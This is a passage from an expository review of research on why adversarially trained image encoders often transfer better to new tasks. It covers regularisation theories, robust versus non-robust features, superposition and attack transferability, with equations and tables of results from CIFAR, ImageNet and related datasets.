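The trained encoder belongs to $\mathcal F$, so its difference can't exceed the largest one. Its source head is at best as good as the ideal head, so subtracting the source head's loss instead of the ideal head's can't increase $\tau$. Regularisation removes encoders from $\mathcal F$, and the maximum over a smaller set can't be larger, so the bound on $\tau$ either falls or stays the same.

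The bound is also provably tight, in the sense that for any source task, $\tau$ equals $d_{\mathcal F}(S,T)$ for some target task. That target may be nothing like practical tasks such as classifying house numbers or bird species, so the bound can still be loose for those.

The theorem implies that the target loss is at most the source loss plus $d_{\mathcal F}(S,T)$. Shrinking $\mathcal F$ reduces $d_{\mathcal F}(S,T)$ but can increase the source loss, because the remaining encoders may fit the source task badly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Their theory therefore predicts that regularisation lowers an upper bound on relative loss, but not whether it raises accuracy on the target task.

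The theory treats adversarial training as one regulariser among many. A network with ReLU activations is linear within small regions of the space of images. If the attacker's whole ball lies inside one such region, the largest change the attacker can cause in the output is $\varepsilon$ times the most that the network's matrix of derivatives, its Jacobian, can stretch a perturbation. Penalising the worst-case change is then equivalent to penalising the Jacobian. Xu and colleagues prove, under further conditions, that a stronger penalty of this kind leaves a strictly smaller set of encoders. Their result covers a variant of adversarial training that adds this penalty to the clean loss. The equivalence is exact only for balls that fit inside one linear region, although earlier experiments found that it holds approximately for much larger ones.

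### Regularisation without adversarial training

Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders with different kinds and strengths of regularisation and tested them by linear probing on two pairs of tasks, CIFAR-10 to SVHN and ImageNet to CIFAR-10. They chose CIFAR-10 as the target for ImageNet because Salman and colleagues had found an especially strong link between robustness and transfer there, which makes any negative correlation on this pair more striking.

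Robustness meant accuracy on the source task under 20-step PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25. To measure relative transfer, the researchers calculated how much target accuracy had changed compared with a standard network, then subtracted the change in source accuracy:

$$\text{relative score}=(\text{acc}_T-\text{acc}_S)-(\text{acc}_T^{\text{std}}-\text{acc}_S^{\text{std}}).$$

In the experiment with the clearest result, Xu and colleagues varied the norm of the source head, a measure of how large its weights are. As the norm grew, relative transfer improved and robustness fell, with a correlation of around −0.9 between the two. Their explanation is that a head with large weights lets the encoder produce smaller features, which in their theory is a form of regularisation. But the encoder and head together become more sensitive to changes in the image, so they are easier to attack.

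This explanation doesn't follow directly from the theorem. If features become ten times smaller, a new linear head with weights ten times larger gives the same scores. So when the head's weights can be any size, limiting the size of the features alone does not reduce $d_{\mathcal F}(S,T)$. Feature size can still matter in practice, because the new head was trained for only 40 passes through the data with a fixed schedule of step sizes. But then the result may depend partly on that schedule.

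Xu and colleagues also penalised the encoder's Jacobian and, in a separate test, the size of its weights. Both penalties improved relative transfer, but large ones substantially reduced robustness. Adding random noise to the source images, or storing their colours with fewer bits, also improved relative transfer. Small changes to the images increased robustness, but large ones reduced it.

For the ImageNet encoders, either blurring the source images or shrinking and re-enlarging them improved relative transfer to CIFAR-10 and reduced robustness. However, enlarged CIFAR-10 images are themselves blurry, so these treatments may help simply by making the source images look more like the target images. This possibility weakens the support for the regularisation theory.

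Rotating or shifting the source images had no clear effect on transfer. The theory predicted this, because one of its conditions for a treatment to act as a regulariser is that the treatment must leave the image unchanged on average, and rotating by a fixed angle or shifting along a fixed axis does not. In slides about the work, Xu and colleagues summarise their account as a causal chain in which adversarial training acts as regularisation, which improves transfer.

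### Does target accuracy actually rise?

The relative score can rise while the encoder gets worse at the target task. In Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 results, adversarial training at $\varepsilon=3$ lowered accuracy by 12.97 points on ImageNet and by 11.25 points on Birdsnap with linear probing. This gives a relative score of +1.72, which counts as better transfer.

The same problem affects some of the regularisation results. Xu and colleagues attribute the low robustness of heavily regularised encoders to strong penalties reducing source accuracy. Lower source accuracy also raises the relative score, unless target accuracy falls by at least as much. The drop in source accuracy may therefore explain part of the negative correlation between robustness and relative transfer.

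An appendix to the paper compares absolute accuracy on the target tasks. At a suitable strength, most of the regularisers and image treatments improved on standard training, and some did better than adversarial training. In other cases target accuracy fell, notably with a strong Jacobian penalty. These results support a narrower claim than the headline one, namely that adversarial training is not the only way to improve an encoder for these two targets, but more regularisation does not reliably raise target accuracy.

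None of the regularised encoders was shown to be robust in the security sense. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25 lets an attacker shift every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.1 of its 255 levels, and every value of a 224-by-224 ImageNet image by less than a fifth of a level. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses a budget of 2, which is eight times larger. When Xu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with three of AutoAttack's four attacks, they reduced the budget to 0.2 to keep the trend visible. The correlation of −0.9 therefore describes encoders that are all weakly protected, to varying degrees, and can't be extended to encoders that withstand serious attacks.

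Robust accuracy is also a poor measure of how stable an encoder is. Suppose one network scores 94% on unaltered images and 40% under attack, and another scores 60% and 36%. The first has higher robust accuracy, but the second keeps 60% of its correct answers under attack, compared with 43% for the first. A heavily regularised encoder might resemble the second network, with stable features but poor source accuracy. Xu and colleagues' experiments therefore don't rule out that stable features help transfer even when high robust accuracy does not.

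### Adversarial training as a filter for weak signals

*Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves a more favourable result in a narrower setting. Its linear model assumes that the useful information in several source tasks lies in the same few directions of a high-dimensional space. The learner estimates those directions from the source tasks, then trains a small classifier on them for a target task with little data. The more accurately it estimates the directions, the better the target classifier will be.

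In a linear model, one can solve the attacker's problem exactly. If the classifier's weights are $w$ and its loss is $-y\,w\cdot x$ for a label $y$ of $1$ or $-1$, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}-y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)=-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

Adversarial training is thus ordinary training plus a penalty of $\varepsilon$ times the norm of the weights. The penalty's effect depends on the attacker's norm. For one source task, let $\hat\mu$ be the average of $yx$ over the training examples, which points from one class towards the other. If the weights can have a length of at most 1, the best weights against an $\ell_2$ attacker point along $\hat\mu$ when it is longer than $\varepsilon$, and are zero otherwise. The calculation therefore excludes tasks with a weak signal, in which noise could easily distort the estimated direction.

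With an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, training instead moves every coordinate of $\hat\mu$ towards zero by $\varepsilon$, stopping at zero, then rescales the result. If $\hat\mu=(0.9,\,0.05,\,-0.04)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the vector becomes $(0.8,0,0)$ and then $(1,0,0)$. If the small entries were only noise, the new direction is more accurate than $\hat\mu$.

Both effects depend on the data. Dropping weak tasks helps if the remaining tasks still cover all the shared directions, and removing weak coordinates helps if the true signal is concentrated in a few strong ones. If the target task depends on a faint signal, the same filtering removes useful information. An intermediate $\varepsilon$ is therefore best in this model, which fits Salman and colleagues' finding that large values of $\varepsilon$ harmed transfer to Birdsnap.

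Source images without labels can also improve the estimated directions. In pseudo-labelling, a classifier trained on the labelled images guesses labels for the rest, and the learner uses both sets. The extra images reduce noise in the estimates if the guesses are accurate enough. Deng and colleagues find in theory and in experiments with deep networks that pseudo-labelling improves transfer, and that adding adversarial training can improve it further. Adversarial training suppresses some of the noise that remains. Since pseudo-labelling helps by itself, this account also implies that adversarial training is not necessary for better transfer.

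The theorems give adversarial training a smaller upper bound on target error under the stated assumptions, but they do not prove that its actual error is always lower. The model also leaves out most of what a deep encoder does. Xu and colleagues add that the proof relies implicitly on regularisation. The term $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$ is a standard regulariser, so Deng and colleagues' result is better read as a worked example of the regularisation theory than as an alternative to it.

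*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of analysis to a two-layer nonlinear network. It assumes that each input combines a few active features from a large set. Many networks then come close to the lowest possible clean loss, including ones whose hidden units each respond to a mixture of features. Adversarial training favours networks in which almost every unit responds to just one feature. In this setting, robustness selects among networks that are equally accurate on clean data, so it does more than reduce the number of available functions. The paper's main result for later tasks is that robustness can carry over to them, but this does not establish that clean accuracy on those tasks improves.

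### Less information about the image, better linear transfer

Terzi and colleagues argue that adversarial training reduces the information an encoder's features contain about the image, yet makes those features more useful for distant tasks. This at first seems to conflict with the fact that an image can be roughly reconstructed from robust features, which suggests that they have kept a great deal of information.

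The apparent contradiction comes from two meanings of "information". *Fisher information* measures how strongly the features respond when the image changes slightly. Terzi and colleagues show that for a small perturbation of size $\varepsilon$, the largest change in the distribution of the features is approximately

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\lambda_{\max},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sensitivity in the direction to which the features respond most. Adversarial training keeps this worst-case change small, so it lowers the Fisher information.

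Random noise constrains a network less than adversarial training does, because it penalises sensitivity averaged over all directions. If a network is sensitive in only one of the 3,072 directions in a CIFAR-10 image, random noise penalises that sensitivity 1/3,072 as much as an adversarial perturbation of the same size. This may explain why random noise helped transfer less than adversarial training did in Utrera and colleagues' experiments. The two methods may be weak and strong versions of the same regulariser.

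Reconstruction depends on a different quantity, *effective information*, which Terzi and colleagues define as the information that survives after they add noise to the network's weights. Without the noise, one could in principle recover an image exactly from its features as long as no two images have the same features, even if the feature vectors differ only slightly. The noise imitates the random fluctuations of training and is larger for weights that have little effect on the loss.

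Suppose one feature has the value 3.17, and the source task depends only on whether it exceeds 3. With noise of about 0.1 during training, the source head can rely on the 3 but not on the last digit. After training, the engineer freezes the encoder and the noise disappears, so a new head can use the last digit if it helps with the target task. An encoder can thus contain little effective information for its source classifier and still retain details that another task needs.

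Terzi and colleagues also found that robust training reduced how much information the weights contained about the source dataset. They measured this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by testing how sharply the loss rose when the weights changed. An encoder that depends less on its particular source images could do better on unfamiliar ones, but the link between this measurement and better transfer is an intuition that has not been proved.

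### Distance between tasks

If robust encoders keep details that the source task didn't need, their advantage should grow as the target becomes less like the source. Terzi and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50, retraining only the head and the normalisation layer just before it. They used an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 for the CIFAR sources and 3 for ImageNet. The table gives selected clean accuracies in percent.

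| Source | Target | Robust | Standard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 44.92 | 35.76 | +9.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 58.34 | 36.60 | +21.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.47 | 80.18 | −5.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 70.61 | 55.60 | +15.01 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.78 | 84.72 | +9.06 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 76.90 | 50.46 | +26.44 |
| ImageNet | Flowers | 93.15 | 95.48 | −2.33 |
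| ImageNet | Cars | 40.47 | 50.12 | −9.65 |
| ImageNet | Indoor scenes | 63.06 | 72.84 | −9.78 |
| ImageNet | Birds | 35.91 | 53.58 | −17.67 |
| ImageNet | Dogs | 66.25 | 88.39 | −22.14 |

The robust encoder does better than the standard encoder on house numbers and worse on birds, cars and dogs. The dog photographs come from ImageNet, so this target differs little from the standard encoder's training data. Terzi and colleagues used the datasets' features to estimate the distance between them and found that this distance correlated with the robust encoder's advantage.

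For the ImageNet encoders, distance is hard to separate from resolution because the robust encoder leads on targets made up of tiny enlarged images and trails on those made up of sharp photographs. The CIFAR sources are more informative because their images are about as small as the targets'. The robust CIFAR-10 encoder still leads by almost 22 points on SVHN, so low resolution can't be the whole explanation. But SVHN's house numbers are also simple shapes, so a preference for shape could also explain the lead.

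Another result is evidence against the idea that standard encoders discard what distant tasks need. Terzi and colleagues repeated the transfer from CIFAR-100 while also retraining the network's normalisation layers, which rescale and shift its internal values. The robust encoder's lead fell from 15.01 points to 0.22 on SVHN and from 15.50 to 0.58 on handwritten digits. The standard encoder's main filters had not changed, so they could already extract most of the patterns needed. Perhaps its features were poorly scaled or arranged for a linear head. With full fine-tuning, the robust encoder's lead on SVHN was 0.03 points.

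Terzi and colleagues' own table gives reason to doubt their conclusion that adversarial training is the best choice for a general-purpose encoder when the later tasks are unknown. A developer who expects ordinary photographs of birds, cars or rooms would lose about 10 to 18 points by following this advice at $\varepsilon=3$, although a smaller $\varepsilon$ might avoid much of the loss.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

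All three accounts hold that adversarial training makes an encoder less sensitive. Xu and colleagues describe this through the Jacobian, Deng and colleagues through the norm of the weights, and Terzi and colleagues through Fisher information. Each account allows for some loss of source accuracy, so each is compatible with a best budget well below the largest one. They differ on which constraints should help and on which tasks.

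In a decisive experiment, researchers would use one architecture and one source dataset to train encoders adversarially, with random noise, with a Jacobian penalty and with ordinary weight penalties. They would then compare encoders with equal source accuracy. This avoids the weakness of the relative score, because a difference in target accuracy could not come from one encoder being worse at the source task. They would also measure how far each encoder's features move under a strong attack. If regularisation in general improves transfer, encoders under equally tight constraints should transfer about equally well, even when some are much easier to attack. Researchers would have to define "equally tight" in advance, because otherwise any result could fit the theory. If low sensitivity improves transfer, target accuracy should rise with the stability of the features, whichever method produced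 it.

Varying the amount of source data would test Deng and colleagues' account. If adversarial training mainly suppresses noise, its advantage should shrink as the number of labelled source images increases. Testing Terzi and colleagues' explanation, which is based on distance, would require both unfamiliar tasks with sharp images, such as medical scans or satellite photographs, and familiar objects at low resolution. Robust encoders should gain most on the unfamiliar tasks if distance explains their advantage, and on the low-resolution images if resolution does.

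## Which features do robust and standard encoders learn, and which are useful elsewhere?

We cannot tell from an encoder's sensitivity which image patterns its features respond to. Two encoders could both recognise cats, one from the animal's outline and the other from a faint texture that no person would notice. How well each suits a new task depends partly on whether the patterns it uses are also useful for that task.

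### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. They rescale each feature so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. For a task with two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is *$\rho$-useful* if

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0.$$

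It is *$\gamma$-robustly useful* if it stays useful after an attacker has applied the worst perturbation from the permitted set $\Delta(x)$ to every image:

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on unaltered images but fails the second test. An attacker can reverse its relation to the label.

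If a feature is linear, $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, an $\ell_2$ attacker can lower $y\,f(x)$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, as in Deng and colleagues' linear model. The feature's usefulness then falls from $\rho$ to $\rho-\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. Because every feature has variance 1, a feature that measures a direction in which images hardly vary needs large weights. Suppose two features both have $\rho=0.6$ and the attack budget is $\varepsilon=0.5$. If images vary along the first direction with a standard deviation of 5, then $\|w\|_2=0.2$ and the usefulness under attack is 0.5. If they vary along the second with a standard deviation of 0.5, then $\|w\|_2=2$ and the usefulness under attack is −0.4. Ordinary training doesn't favor the first feature, since both predict the label equally well without an attack.

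Ilyas and colleagues also calculate how adversarial training changes the balance in a simple model. Each class is a Gaussian cloud of points, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma_*$, and the classifier weights the input by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Ordinary training learns the true covariance. For small budgets, and after a slight simplification of the problem, adversarial training learns

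$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2},$$

where $\lambda$ grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. Take $1/\lambda=0.1$ and two directions with true variances of 10 and 0.01. The learned variances are about 10.2 and 0.137. The classifier's weight on the first direction falls by 2%, and its weight on the second falls to about a fourteenth of its former value. In this model, adversarial training keeps the broad patterns almost intact and suppresses the faint ones, however well they predict the label.

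### A training set built from robust features

To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They first trained a ResNet-50 adversarially with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. For each training image $x$, they then picked another training image at random, changed it by gradient descent until its features under the robust network were close to those of $x$, and gave it the label of $x$. The starting image was unrelated to that label, so any pattern left over from it should be useless for prediction. Only the patterns that the robust network uses should remain predictive.

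They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with features from a standard network. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Training images | Training method | Clean | Robust, $\varepsilon=0.25$ | Robust, $\varepsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
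| Rebuilt from robust features | Standard | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Rebuilt from standard features | Standard | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

The network in the third row was trained without adversarial images, yet it kept 48.20% accuracy at the smaller budget. The control network had slightly higher clean accuracy and almost no robustness, so the rebuilding procedure alone does not produce robustness. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to rebuild the images. The training data therefore affect robustness, but changing them provided only part of the benefit of adversarial training. At the larger budget, the third network had less than a third of the robust accuracy that adversarial training gives.

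### Images with apparently wrong labels

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images. They chose a new class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly so that a standard network predicted that class, and gave the image the new label. A picture of a dog, changed too little for a person to notice, might now be labeled "cat".

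In one version, they chose the new class at random, so the visible content was almost useless for predicting the label. In the other, they gave each class its own fixed wrong label, for example "cat" for all dogs, so a network that relied on the visible content would misclassify the real test images. They trained new networks on the relabelled images and tested them on unaltered images with the true labels. Besides CIFAR-10, they used Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine groups.

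| Training labels | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| New class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Same wrong class for each true class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the networks must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in unaltered photographs. The last row is the stronger evidence. When the new labels are random, the perturbation can weakly link robust features to the label, and Gabriel Goh found that this leakage alone gives a small amount of accuracy. When the labels follow a fixed wrong pattern, robust features lower accuracy on the real test set, so they can't explain a score of 43.7%.

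The experiment does not show that every adversarial image works this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images, and a new network could not learn to classify by training on them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some vulnerability may have other causes. The formal definition also has a gap, because a useful, non-robust feature could be the sum of a robust feature and a fragile but meaningless one. Ilyas and colleagues reply that networks trained on such sums would not have passed the relabelling test.

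### Turning features back into images

The rebuilding procedure works only if the features hold enough information to guide it. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied this directly with standard and robust ResNet-50 networks. They started from one image $x_1$ and searched for a change $\delta$ that would give it the features of a second image $x_2$:

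$$\min_\delta\|f(x_1+\delta)-f(x_2)\|_2 .$$

With the standard encoder, the search matched the features closely, but the result still looked like $x_1$. So two images that look completely different to a person could have nearly identical features. With the robust encoder, the result looked like $x_2$, whatever image the search started from.

Part of this follows from low sensitivity. If the features move by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the image, then

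$$\|\delta\|_2\ge\frac{\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2}{L}$$

for any change that matches the features exactly. For a feature distance of 10, an encoder with $L=0.5$ requires a change of at least 20, while one with $L=50$ might allow a change of 0.2. Engstrom and colleagues measured this pattern. They could not closely match a target's robust features until they allowed changes much larger than the training budget. The inequality doesn't say what the changed image will look like, however, so its resemblance to $x_2$ is a separate finding. It suggests that images with similar robust features usually share visible content.

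The encoders in the main experiments had learned only the nine animal groups of Restricted ImageNet, but inversion also produced recognisable versions of objects from other classes, and even of structured random patterns. This result is the most relevant to transfer because it shows that a robust encoder keeps more information about an image than its source labels require. Engstrom and colleagues also changed images to increase one feature at a time. With the robust encoder, increasing a given feature produced much the same recognisable pattern from different starting images, whereas with the standard encoder it mostly produced patterns that people could not interpret.

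Failed inversion shows that some artificial images have the same standard features as a given photograph. Standard features may still contain the information a new task needs, because the head only has to tell real photographs apart, and two real photographs may have clearly different features. Terzi and colleagues found that retraining just the normalisation layers of a standard encoder removed most of its disadvantage on house numbers.

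### Feature stability and robust accuracy

An encoder's robust accuracy need not match the stability of its features. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured both for 48 small networks trained on handwritten digits, using either ordinary training or one of three kinds of adversarial training at five budgets. To assess stability, they measured how far an attack moved an image's features, relative to the typical distance between two unaltered images, and how often the unaltered image was among the ten nearest neighbours of its attacked version.

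Networks trained against the $\ell_\infty$ attack lost the least accuracy when the researchers tested each network against the attack it was trained on. But at the higher budgets, these networks had the least stable features of the three adversarially trained groups. At the highest budget, only 30% of attacked images still had their original among their ten nearest neighbours.

Unequal attacks explain much of the disagreement. At the same nominal budget, the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that changes every pixel value by the full budget, lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 23.2 percentage points. The study's $\ell_\infty$ attack lowered it by only 5.5 points, so networks tested on that attack had an easier test. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also used only one-step attacks and simple networks, and they measured stability after compressing the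 features to three dimensions, which may distort distances. No adversarially trained network had less stable features than the ordinary one, so the results do not contradict the basic claim that adversarial training stabilises features. The study did not test the networks on new tasks.

### Do other learning methods use non-robust features?

Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features are useful to networks trained on labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a feature should count as useful only if several learning methods can use it. They compared four:

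- supervised learning, which uses class labels;
- contrastive learning, in which an encoder learns to give similar features to altered copies of one image and different features to other images;
- masked-image learning, in which a network fills in hidden parts of an image;
- diffusion learning, in which a network removes noise from an image.

They rebuilt CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, from the features of robust and standard supervised networks, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They trained an encoder with each method on each rebuilt set, then added a linear head. For each learning method $T$, they divided the accuracy obtained from the rebuilt images by the accuracy obtained from the originals, and took the worst result:

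$$\min_T\frac{U_T(\text{rebuilt images})}{U_T(\text{original images})}.$$

| Dataset | Worst score, robust features | Worst score, non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

On CIFAR-10, even the worst method kept 79% of its usual accuracy with robust features, but the worst kept 31% with non-robust features, and guessing alone would account for part of that 31%. Supervised learning still scored 0.645 with the non-robust features on Tiny-ImageNet, so the images did contain a usable signal. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning method.

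The non-robust images in the main test were made by slightly changing other training images, so most of them visibly showed a different class from their label. Li and colleagues trained the linear head on these same images. A contrastive encoder might learn good features of the visible objects and still score badly, because the labels depend on a faint pattern that its features do not capture. The low scores are therefore good evidence that the other methods mostly fail to pick up the faint patterns, but much weaker evidence of how well those encoders would classify ordinary images if the head were trained on ordinary data.

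Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from encoders trained with the other three methods. They built the resulting images from random noise. The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent when each learning method used these images.

| Source of the non-robust features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive encoder | 18.71 | 60.02 | 10.09 | 13.66 |
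| Masked-image encoder | 12.02 | 21.65 | 22.19 | 15.47 |
| Diffusion encoder | 14.07 | 14.11 | 18.07 | 31.08 |

Each method did best with features from an encoder trained the same way, although in the second row contrastive learning did almost as well. So self-supervised encoders also have non-robust features, but these differ from the supervised ones. This is the clearest evidence that robust features are more general. But the experiment changed only the learning method, not the dataset, so it cannot show that non-robust features are useless when an engineer trains only a head for a new task.

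### Robust images do not guarantee robust encoders

Li and colleagues also claim that even robust features do not stay robust when other methods learn from them. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 from the features of a robust supervised encoder, then trained new encoders on the rebuilt images without adversarial training. Under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 3.52% for supervised learning, 2.73% for masked-image learning and 0.23% for contrastive learning. Rebuilding the images from a robust contrastive encoder raised the worst result only to 1.16%.

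These figures are far worse than the 48.20% and 21.85% of Ilyas and colleagues, but the tests allowed larger perturbations. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ size of about 0.87, well above the earlier budgets of 0.25 and 0.5. When Li and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and rebuilt the images from an $\ell_2$-robust network, supervised learning reached 18.93% under AutoAttack. This is close to the earlier 21.85%, so the original supervised result largely holds under a stronger attack. In a similar test, augmenting the training images with random flips and crops raised robust accuracy from 8.24% to 19.49%.

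The dispute is partly about the word "feature". Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function that a network computes from an image. Li and colleagues define it as a filter that turns one image into another, so an image can contain features. A rebuilt image can produce stable features in the robust encoder that guided its construction and still contain fragile patterns that a new encoder learns to use. So robustness is a property of the encoder's function, and a developer can't count on passing it on through the images alone. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that the data are not the only source of vulnerability.

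### Fragile parts of meaningful patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, offer a reason why robust and non-robust features may be hard to separate. They suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger, meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to predictive quirks of the dataset unrelated to recognisable objects. An attacker can alter the whiskers with a tiny change, even though they are a real part of the cat.

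They compared these ideas by training networks on relabelled images like those of Ilyas and colleagues, so that only non-robust features were useful. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt from a robust network's features, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature responded to unrelated patterns, the networks should do no better than chance.

On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, networks trained with random new labels scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on images rebuilt from adversarially trained networks. With the fixed wrong labels, which control for leakage, they scored between 11.1% and 14.3%. These scores are only slightly above chance, but they should have been below it if the two kinds of feature were unconnected, because the visible content would have led the networks to wrong answers.

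Springer and colleagues also report 21.8% to 24.4% for the fixed wrong labels on similar images from nine ImageNet animal groups, where they put chance at 11.1%. However, dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes in Ilyas and colleagues' grouping. If the test images keep those proportions, a network could beat 11.1% by often answering "dog", without recognising anything, so the CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret.

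The rebuilt images are a larger source of uncertainty, because the test assumes that gradient descent adds only robust patterns to them. Li and colleagues trained fragile encoders on images made in nearly the same way, so those images must contain some fragile, predictive patterns. The patterns could be there because fragile features naturally accompany robust ones, as whiskers come with a cat's face, or because the rebuilding procedure is imperfect. The experiments show that robust and fragile features overlap in practice, but they don't measure how much of the overlap exists in natural photographs.

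Removing dataset quirks should help transfer to almost any new task, but removing fragile details, such as small parts of real objects, could hurt it. This could explain why training with large perturbation budgets reduced accuracy on Birdsnap.

### Many features in few dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the fragility to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A network can do this if few features are active at once, but the feature directions can't all be at right angles to each other. If $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the directions of two features, activating the first by $a_i$ also appears to activate the second by $a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$.

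For ordinary images these side effects are small, and the network can learn a threshold that removes them, but an attacker can make them add up. Suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker activates each of them by 0.1. Each contributes 0.01, so together they contribute 0.5, which may exceed the threshold. The perturbation looks like noise because it combines many unrelated features.

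Gorton and Lewis tested this in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. Making the features active less often increased superposition and, apart from one dip, made the network easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one example they examined closely, the average overlap between features was twice as high in the non-robust network as in the robust one. Superposition and robustness therefore each affected the other in the toy model, though robust networks were often harder to attack than their amount of superposition would predict. The arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter too.

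The evidence from real encoders is weaker. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to the features of ImageNet ResNet-18 networks from Salman and colleagues, trained at $\ell_2$ budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder approximates each feature vector using a few entries from a large learned dictionary, which should be easier when superposition is low. With the same number of entries, reconstruction was better for the more robust networks. But the researchers could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could test only whether robustness affects it. The measurement is also indirect. A robust encoder may represent less detail, which would make its features easier to reconstruct regardless of superposition.

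Superposition could also explain the relabelling experiment, without a separate class of faint cat patterns. A perturbation towards "cat" could activate many genuine features that overlap with the network's cat feature, and a new network could learn from that mixture. However, the new network would have to learn similar enough overlaps for the mixture to be informative, and the experiments do not directly show that it does.

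If adversarial training reduces superposition, an encoder of the same size can store fewer features. The remaining features might be easier for a linear head to separate, but the encoder might lose some that an unusual task needs. This would also fit Salman and colleagues' result that extra width improved transfer to bird photographs for robust encoders but not for standard ones, because a wider encoder can store more features without overlap. Gorton and Lewis did not test transfer to new tasks, so the link between superposition and transfer remains a hypothesis.

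### Attack transfer as evidence of shared features

When an attack on one network also fools another, this suggests that both depend on similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a standard ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images. Li and colleagues found, however, that while attacks transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, they transferred poorly between networks trained with different learning methods, even when the architecture was the same.

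Robust networks appear to have more in common with each other. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and tested how well attacks transferred among some of these networks and their standard versions. Robust networks were less than a third as accurate under attacks made on other robust networks as under attacks made on standard networks. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training leads different architectures to similar features, but they trained all the robust networks with the same procedure, which could also have made them alike.

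Their test allowed large perturbations and counted any wrong answer as a success. Wang and colleagues warn that such tests can overstate attack transfer, because a large perturbation may damage the image for every network. When perturbations were kept much smaller, attacks designed against one robust classifier fooled another on well under a tenth of images on average. That rate is low, but these classifiers also resisted more than half of the attacks made directly on them. Wang and colleagues also compared networks without trying to fool them, by mapping which pixels most affected each network's loss. The maps of standard networks were noisy and differed from one another, while those of robust networks concentrated on meaningful parts of the image and were similar even across architectures.

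The amount of robustness also matters. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) made adversarial images on ResNet-50 networks trained at different budgets and tried them on standard networks. Each attack had to produce one particular wrong class, which general damage to an image would rarely do. Images from slightly robust networks transferred best, including to vision transformers and to CLIP, while those from standard networks almost never succeeded against CLIP. The researchers also compared the networks' features directly and again found the greatest overlap with slightly robust networks. They suggest that highly robust networks stop using many of the fragile patterns that standard networks depend on.

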